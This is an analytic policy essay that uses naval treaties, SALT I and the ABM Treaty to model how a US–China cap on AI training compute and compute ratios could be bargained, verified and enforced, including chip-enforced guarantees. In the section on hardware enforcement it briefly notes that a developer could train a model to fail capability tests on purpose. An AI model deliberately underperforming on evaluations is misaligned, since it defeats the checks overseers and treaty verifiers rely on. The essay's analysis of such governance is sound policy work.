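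The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists Japan's three demands for the London conference of 1930: 70 per cent of American tonnage in these smaller classes overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Japan got 69.75 per cent overall, 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 52,700 tons of submarines, equal to the American allowance. The United States also promised to delay three of its heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan's actual share in that class slightly above 70 per cent until 1936. The treaty extended the halt in battleship building to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

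By the navy's own calculations, Japan had nearly everything it needed for six years, but the agreement still caused a political crisis. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, sent in March, contains a press report of objections by Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff. He complained about the heavy cruisers and about a gap in submarine building before 1936. By this time he thought even 70 per cent was too little, and he told a colleague that the real issue was no longer naval power but national prestige. His supporters accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces by signing against the staff's advice. The government ratified the treaty in October 1930, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, the following month.

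In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave both treaties when they expired in 1936. Some of its ships already violated them. It listed the aircraft carriers *Hiryu* and *Soryu* at 10,500 tons each, but Zimm puts them above 18,000. The United States had not built all the cruisers and destroyers it was allowed, and by 1936 the overall ratio between the two fleets was close to 10:7, about what Japan had demanded for almost thirty years.

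The open race that followed was much worse for Japan. Congress authorised a vast naval expansion, and on 1 December 1941 the United States had 82 major surface warships under construction against Japan's 21. Japan was building about a quarter as many ships as the United States, whereas the treaty had guaranteed it three-fifths of American strength in capital ships. The Japanese could see that their favourable ratio would not last, which gave them a reason to strike while they still had it. In the break-even calculation above, a state that expects to lose the race should accept a riskier cap. Japanese admirals made the opposite choice, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that the navy's leaders did not see the important strategic benefits arms control had brought them.

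Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and its invasion of China had more to do with the Pacific war than the naval ratio did. But the ratio shows how long a grievance over ten percentage points can last, even when both sides' calculations suggest that the limit makes attack a poor bet.

### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. The interim agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May froze their missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a permanent treaty. It openly allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. By the American count, the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,618. A protocol allowed up to 710 launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones, but each side could reach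 its limit only by retiring older missiles. After those retirements, the combined totals would be 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or 38 per cent more.

American negotiators had reasons to accept this. The agreement left out bombers, of which the United States had many more. It also counted launchers instead of warheads, and the Americans had begun to fit several independently aimed warheads to each missile. They had no plans to build more launchers during the five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly. The freeze was meant to stop that build-up before it could threaten America's land-based missiles.

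Senator Henry Jackson thought the freeze would preserve the threat. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and its larger missiles could carry heavier payloads, so once its engineers had mastered multiple warheads, it might be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution by which Congress approved the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

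Later negotiators followed the instruction. At Vladivostok in 1974, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The 1979 SALT II treaty kept equal totals, but the Senate never approved it.

Equal totals did not stop striking power from growing. A side that replaced the single warhead on each of 1,000 missiles with three had 3,000 warheads and the same number of launchers. Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, had foreseen a similar problem. Ernest May recalls in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that Bull warned the superpowers against limiting only intercontinental missiles, because the limits on big-gun ships had encouraged navies to develop carriers and submarines instead. A cap on FLOP has the same weakness, and it may show sooner, because better algorithms raise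 what a given number of FLOP can do every year without any visible test, whereas fitting three warheads to a missile took years of engineering and flight tests that the other side could watch.

### What superiority is for

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, lost patience with the argument over numbers. At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, he asked what strategic superiority meant at such levels of weapons, and added, "What do you do with it?" He implied that a few hundred extra missiles give a country no usable advantage if both sides can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker.

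Paul Nitze, a former member of the SALT delegation, gave the best-known answer in *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente* (1976). He imagined a Soviet strike that hit American silos and bomber bases but spared the cities. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy hardened silos, so his main option would be to attack Soviet cities. The Soviet Union would have enough missiles in reserve to destroy American cities in return. Nitze thought a president in that position might give in, and that both governments would foresee this, which would affect every crisis even if nobody fired a missile.

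Robert Jervis, a political scientist, replied in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that such comparisons matter little once each side can destroy the other's society. A leader who stands to lose dozens of cities has little reason to care who would have more missiles left afterwards. Powell's inequality supports him when war would be that destructive. Kissinger later wrote in his memoirs that his question had reflected fatigue and exasperation, not analysis.

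The historical evidence is divided too. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way in crises between nuclear powers. In the same journal issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* found that nuclear weapons do little to help a state force others to give something up. The two studies define success differently and cover different sets of cases, and nuclear crises are rare, so neither settles whether an unusable lead has political value.

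The Senate's vote matters more for a compute cap than who was right. The United States had a secure second strike and more warheads, yet its legislators refused to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in the next treaty. Some feared a future Soviet advantage, which fits the first premise. Others worried about how inferiority would look to allies and rivals. The gap of 2,358 to 1,710 was small compared with nine to one in compute.

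### A line in kilometres per second

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as the interim agreement. It limited defences against long-range missiles because such defences can make a first strike more tempting. The treaty banned nationwide defences but let each side protect two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but closed its defensive site after a few months.

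Neither side wanted to give up defences against aircraft and short-range missiles. The treaty therefore allowed them, but forbade giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". It did not say how fast or far a missile had to fly to count as strategic. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, suggested to the Senate in 1972 that tests against targets faster than about 2 kilometres a second would break the ban on testing, but the two governments never agreed on that figure.

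The gap began to matter after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted better defences for its troops and allies, and some of the planned interceptors looked capable of hitting more than Scuds. After almost four years of talks, ministers from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York in September 1997.

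| Speed of the interceptor | Fastest target allowed in tests | Longest-range target allowed in tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 3,500 km | Permitted |
| Above 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 3,500 km | Each state judges whether its own system complies |

The second statement also banned interceptors based in space for this purpose. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at about 7 kilometres a second, so a limit of 5 appeared to leave a safe margin below the capability both sides feared. No other arms agreement comes as close to what a compute cap would have to do, because negotiators took a dangerous capability that lay on a continuous scale, chose quantities outsiders could measure, and set the limits some way below the dangerous level.

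Several physicists doubted that the margin was real. In a 1994 article, *Highly Capable Theater Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, Lisbeth Gronlund, George Lewis, Theodore Postol and David Wright argued that a system able to stop the fastest permitted targets would also have considerable ability against strategic missiles. In a simplified example, a radar detects a warhead 500 kilometres away and an interceptor leaves at once to meet it head-on at 3 kilometres a second. If the warhead travels at 5 kilometres a second, they meet after 62.5 seconds, when the interceptor has flown 188 kilometres. If it travels at 7 kilometres a second, they meet after 50 seconds and the interceptor has flown 150 kilometres, only a fifth less.

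In the same example, a satellite that doubled the detection distance would double the interceptor's reach without breaking either speed limit. The statements restricted a country's tests and, for slower systems, the interceptor's speed, but not the sensors and software around it. A run limit likewise does not cover what developers can add after training.

Russia had also wanted firm limits on faster interceptors, including one the US Navy was planning. The United States refused, so the second row of the table leaves the decision to each state. The parties had agreed on how to test the systems closest to the line, but not on whether those systems were legal. Many Republicans in Congress, by contrast, saw no reason to restrict defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran for the sake of a treaty with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

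Bill Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000 and made another treaty, START II, conditional on American approval of them, so neither the agreements nor START II took effect. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. The line had been drawn to reassure two states about each other, but Bush cited threats from elsewhere as his reason for leaving. Finke quotes his explanation that the treaty hindered the government in protecting Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

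The United States has not gained a decisive missile defence since withdrawing from the treaty. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop intercontinental missiles. The treaty had allowed 100 at one site, but it would have prohibited using even these 44 to defend the whole country, as the United States intended. Russia nevertheless developed new weapons to get past American defences, and Vladimir Putin blamed the withdrawal when he announced them in 2018. Russia was responding to what the defences might become, much as Jackson had worried about warheads that the Soviet Union had yet to build.

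### Plenty on both sides, or too little

Nuclear negotiators could tolerate an error of a few hundred missiles because both sides had far more than they needed to retaliate. A low compute cap instead leaves both sides with too little compute to attack. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) why this position is harder to maintain. The fewer weapons an agreement leaves, the more difference a small violation makes. A hundred hidden missiles hardly matter to a country that has thousands, but they could be decisive against one that has complied and has only a handful.

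Suppose each missile carries one warhead with a 70 per cent chance of destroying an enemy missile in its silo, and one side fires all its missiles at the other's silos. The table shows how many of the victim's missiles survive on average, both when the attacker has obeyed the limit and when it has hidden 50 extra missiles.

| Limit for each side | Survivors if the attacker obeyed | Survivors if it hid 50 more |
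|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 290 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.4 |

If one side cheats under the high limit, the victim loses ten missiles out of 300, but under the low limit the victim loses almost all of its second-strike capability. Even if both sides comply, they are less safe under the low limit, because six surviving missiles deter less than 300. High numbers were wasteful, but they made the ratio between the two sides less important.

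AI rivals cannot simply copy this solution, because nobody has identified an AI capability that, in large enough quantities, would guarantee each of them the power to retaliate whatever the other had. Nuclear weapons, such as those on missile submarines, already provide that guarantee, and the fear is that advanced AI would take it away.

Schelling and Halperin's warning does not fully apply to a compute cap, though. Even in a force of only twenty missiles, each can destroy a city, so every hidden one adds to a weapon that is already decisive. Under a low compute cap, neither state would have such a weapon. A hidden data centre would give its owner a somewhat better model, which would matter little as long as it stayed below the decisive level. The further the cap lies below that level, the more cheating the agreement could survive. But if the advantage depends on the ratio between the two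 states' compute, the warning applies in full.

A wide margin in FLOP can also be cheap to cross. Suppose the decisive level were 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach it in about 116 days. At the price they give for these chips, the cluster would cost a little over $300 million, excluding the building and power supply. By contrast, a violator would have had to build hundreds of missiles, silos or submarines in view of reconnaissance satellites to upset the balance of 1972.

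Uncertainty about the level also does more damage when the level is low. If American intelligence had missed 100 Soviet launchers in 1972, the Soviet total would have been about 4 per cent higher than Washington believed, and the American second strike would have been just as secure. The AI limits that Aguirre and Scher et al. propose differ by a factor of a thousand.

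## Treaty terms that make the exact level matter less

In the earlier example, a cap was worth 3 to the weaker state if it worked and meant a loss of 100 if it was set above the decisive level. Suppose the weaker state is China, the compute ratio is nine to one, and Beijing sees a 5 per cent chance that the cap is too high. The deal is then worth 3 − 0.05 × 100, or −2, and Beijing refuses. Negotiators who can't change Beijing's opinion of the decisive level can still lower the cap to make an error less likely, narrow the ratio to make an error less harmful, or add terms that would let the parties correct an error after signing.

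### A wider safety margin

Lowering the cap reassures Beijing less when Beijing is more uncertain about what level of compute would be decisive. Suppose its estimate of that level follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of two powers, so that it sees about a two-thirds chance that the true level is within a factor of 100 of its best guess. Uncertainty this wide would not be unusual, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists proposed training limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If Beijing initially sees a 5 per cent chance that the cap is above the decisive level, cutting the cap to a third lowers that chance to just under 3 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth lowers it to 1.6 per cent. With a standard deviation of one power of ten, the tenfold cut would lower it from 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

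At 1.6 per cent, Beijing signs if the lower cap preserves more than 1.6 of the original gain of 3. Both countries give up the rest of the gain for the sake of the margin, by doing without some AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own low limit would mean forgoing useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. IFP warns against slowing AI lightly, because more advanced systems might speed up economic growth and help find cures for diseases.

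A lower cap is also harder to police. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 73 days to reach a limit of 10²³. Restoring the two-year delay would require monitoring any cluster of more than one or two chips. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

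### A cap that falls on a schedule

Beijing's doubt is 5 per cent only on the day of signing. If better algorithms triple efficiency every year and the cap stays fixed, the doubt rises to 12 per cent after two years and 33 per cent after five, using the same bell curve. Cutting the cap to a third of its level each year would hold the doubt at 5 per cent, but Beijing would still refuse at that figure, so a falling cap has to come with some other concession. Even with those cuts, the doubt would reach 13 per cent after two years if efficiency actually rose tenfold a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

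The parties could instead tie each cut in the compute cap to measured progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues propose that an international body test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to learn how much algorithms had improved despite the ban on research. But developers could use only approved techniques in those training runs, so the tests would probably miss a method a state kept secret.

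Each cut would set off a rush to finish large training runs, just as the treaty itself would. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too, from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they want to stop the research itself. A schedule of cuts can therefore replace a research ban for only a few years.

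### The ratio as insurance

The earlier numbers show roughly how far the compute ratio would have to fall before Beijing signed without changing its estimate. In the ratio form with m at 1, nine times the compute gives the United States a 0.9 chance of winning, and in Powell's model it could then extract 0.20 of the prize by threatening war. If that share corresponds to Beijing's loss of 100, then at four to one, where the American chance is 0.8 and a threat could extract 0.10, the loss is 50. The deal is then worth 3 − 2.5, or 0.5, to Beijing, and it signs. It would refuse at any ratio above about four and a half to one.

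This works like an insurance policy, for which Washington pays in compute and on which Beijing collects only if the cap is too high. If Washington is right that the cap is safe, the payment costs it revenue but little security. It could get from nine to one to four to one in several ways:

- switch off five of its nine units
- hand one unit to China, which leaves eight and two
- stay at nine while China grows to two and a quarter.

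The United States loses far less compute by handing over one unit than by switching off five, but the transfer doubles China's stock. American companies lose nothing at first if China is allowed to grow, but China would need either much better chips of its own or the foreign chips that American export rules now keep from it.

Insurance gives states a reason to exaggerate their doubts. If Beijing gets a better ratio for a 5 per cent doubt and nothing for a 2 per cent doubt, it has a reason to claim 5 per cent. Washington might also worry that China would pool its chips, and the Senate's reaction to SALT I suggests that senators would object to giving up a lead.

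### Separate limits for research and deployment

If the two governments disagree about which kind of lead is decisive, a single quota can't satisfy both, but the treaty could set a run limit, a research quota and a deployment quota, each with its own ratio. Suppose half of Beijing's feared loss would come from faster American research and half from the greater number of American AI workers. Equal research quotas might then cut the loss from 100 to 50, which is enough for Beijing to sign, and Washington could keep most of its advantage in serving customers. The deployment quota would have to stop the United States from using the chips freed from research to run more AI workers. IFP's plan, by contrast, would encourage companies to move research compute into deployment.

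The difficulty is that the same chip can be used for AI research or to run a deployed model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that some chips might carry built-in rules that prevent their use for AI research, but they expect such rules to be very hard to build at first. A finished model that designs better algorithms is also doing research, as are thousands of copies designing interceptors, but an inspector might see only deployed models answering requests. If the treaty counted all this work as research, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, which companies and armed forces would resist.

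### Who can change the limit

A joint technical body could lower the cap if evidence showed it was too high. In the example, Beijing's doubt has to fall from 5 per cent to below 3, so Beijing signs if it expects the body to find and correct more than two in five errors before they do harm.

Scher and colleagues propose such a body, with a director-general who could change the training limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. If the director-general cut the limit because a new method had brought American models close to the decisive level, the United States could veto the cut. China would then lose its protection after thirty days, in the very situation it wanted the body to handle.

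If either state can veto changes to the treaty, the default terms stay in force until both agree to change them. Aarne and Petrie observe that when every state has to approve a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules become. If the treaty already contained a schedule of falling caps, neither state could stop the cuts alone, so the more cautious one could keep them going by refusing to change the schedule. Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which the rules start out strict and can only loosen. That would reassure a state that fears arbitrary new restrictions, but the rules couldn't be tightened if better algorithms made a permitted training run dangerous.

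Neither country has an obvious institution to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American agency is clearly responsible for evaluating models and that China lacks an agency with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI. The two sides also have to agree on what the body is for. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that a post by the Chinese state broadcaster called for talks to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The think tank recommends a narrow joint definition and a working group to explore joint testing. Loss of control might fit such a definition, but the compute ratio would not, because the fear is that technological competition will itself become a security threat.

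### Chips that enforce the agreement

Some researchers would use the hardware itself to verify and enforce the treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. The second processor could certify that a model was trained with less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure, or stop a run that broke the rules. If someone forced the case open, it would erase the keys used to sign these certifications and could also destroy the chip.

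Aarne and Petrie discuss how states could use these chips to preserve a balance of power. States could cap training inputs such as FLOP, which would have the same weaknesses as any limit on training runs, or cap total compute, which they could enforce just by tracking chips. They could also cap models' test scores and have the chips halt training when a model exceeded the cap. That would limit capability directly, but a developer could train a model to fail the tests on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that prevent this a very difficult open problem.

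The most drastic option is a mutual veto. Each chip would need a licence that expired regularly, and each side could disable much of the other's AI by refusing to renew the licences. A narrower version would cover only new kinds of training run or large new deployments. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto rarely, mainly as leverage to make the leading state slow down or share its technology. The veto would appeal to Beijing because it could act when American AI began to look threatening, without having to know the decisive level in advance.

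But Washington could also switch off Chinese AI during a crisis over Taiwan. Suppose this risk lowers Beijing's gain from 3 to 2. Its expected loss then has to fall below 40, so it signs only if it thinks its own veto would work more than 60 per cent of the time. The United States would have nine times as much compute at stake, and its companies would have to depend on chips that Beijing could switch off.

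The hardware may also have flaws. A state that found one could free its own chips and then refuse to approve repairs or new rules for everyone else. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might lead important states to reject rules enforced by the chips. To guard against hidden weaknesses, each bloc could supply its own second processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, expect mechanisms that could resist a competent state to take two to five years to develop.

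Aarne and Petrie also warn that some guarantees may become insufficient if the states' overall strength diverges. For example, they say that freezing armed forces at their current size might not protect a state whose rival had pulled far ahead in technology and wealth. They have a similar worry about promises not to develop anything that undermines nuclear deterrence, because by the time an unforeseen weapon became possible, the weaker state could be too far behind to bargain effectively. They therefore expect weaker states to demand limits on the balance of power early, while leading states prefer narrower promises about security. Their warning seems to apply to a compute cap that preserves a nine-to-one ratio for decades, because the larger state's economic gains could accumulate under it.

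Aarne and Petrie's model of whether states would keep such an agreement gives more hopeful results. They value the existing balance at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning the race is worth 1.5 and an open race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1). They think quick detection would keep the chance below that. However, they assume that the two sides are alike. If nine times the compute gave the United States a 90 per cent chance, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.22, and the United States would gain by doing so unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded 26 per cent. A narrower compute ratio would therefore make the agreement easier to keep as well as easier to sign.

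### The terms compared

The table applies each term to the same starting point. The gains and chances of success are invented. The chances of a wrongly set cap come from the bell curve, and the losses at narrower ratios come from the calculation based on Powell's model.

| Terms | Gain if the cap works | Chance that it is too high | Loss if it is | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine to one, original cap | 3 | 5% | 100 | −2 |
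| The same after two years, cap fixed | 3 | 12% | 100 | −9 |
| The same after two years, cap falling on the right schedule | 3 | 5% | 100 | −2 |
| Cap cut to a tenth | 2 | 1.6% | 100 | +0.4 |
| Cap cut to a third | 2.5 | 3% | 100 | −0.5 |
| Ratio of four to one | 3 | 5% | 50 | +0.5 |
| Ratio of five to one | 3 | 5% | 67 | −0.3 |
| Equal research quotas, deployment capped | 3 | 5% | 50 | +0.5 |
| Joint body that corrects half of all errors | 3 | 2.5% | 100 | +0.5 |
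| Mutual veto that works half the time | 2 | 5% | 50 | −0.5 |
| Cap cut to a third and ratio of five to one | 2.5 | 3% | 67 | +0.5 |

Beijing would reject a cap cut to a third or a ratio of five to one on its own, but it would accept the two together. Combining them spreads the burden, because the lower cap limits both countries while the narrower ratio mainly limits the United States. Without the falling schedule, the value of any of these packages would soon turn negative.

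### When the cap may rise

Few governments would accept a permanent low cap. Finke examines which conditions should be met before the parties raise a run limit. He judges each condition by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately it tracks the risk, how much sovereignty it leaves the parties, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the limit could expire while AI is still dangerous. Progress in safety research and society's readiness tracks the risk better but is harder to verify. A period without AI incidents would be easy to verify, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

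Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. The parties would then have to agree to those conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The notice period should give members time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so he chose the shorter time. Four months is fairly short for a notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could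 build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

A four-month notice period might protect the members against an outsider, but it would do little to protect the weaker member against the stronger one. The United States would already have its data centres, so it could prepare a large run during the notice period and start it the day the limit lapsed. China could not build up from a ninth of American compute in four months. It would want a notice period based on how long it needs to respond, which is many years if the response is new submarines.

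Finke's conditions also concern the danger level. They must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the world could meet all of them without making the decisive level any less threatening. Better methods of control might even make a lead more useful, because a government could then trust a powerful system with military work.

Raising the cap therefore means revisiting the ratio. A tenfold increase in the cap raises Beijing's doubt from 5 per cent to about 13 per cent on the bell curve used above. If the deal is still worth 3, Beijing can then tolerate a loss of only about 24, which means a ratio of about three to one in the same model.

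Raising the limit on each run can also turn an advantage in the number of models into an advantage in their quality, even if neither country's quota changes. Suppose China's quota is enough for ten runs a year at the original limit and America's is enough for ninety. If the limit rises tenfold, China can carry out one run a year at the new limit and the United States nine. If the limit then triples, the United States can still carry out three a year, but China has to save its whole quota for three years to complete one.

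Beijing could refuse the new conditions unless it got a larger quota. But under Finke's terms, the agreement ends if the parties can't agree on conditions or an extension, and the United States would enter the resulting race with nine times the compute. To gain leverage by refusing, Beijing would need the original treaty to set the ratio for each later stage, or to keep the old limit in force until both sides agreed to raise it.
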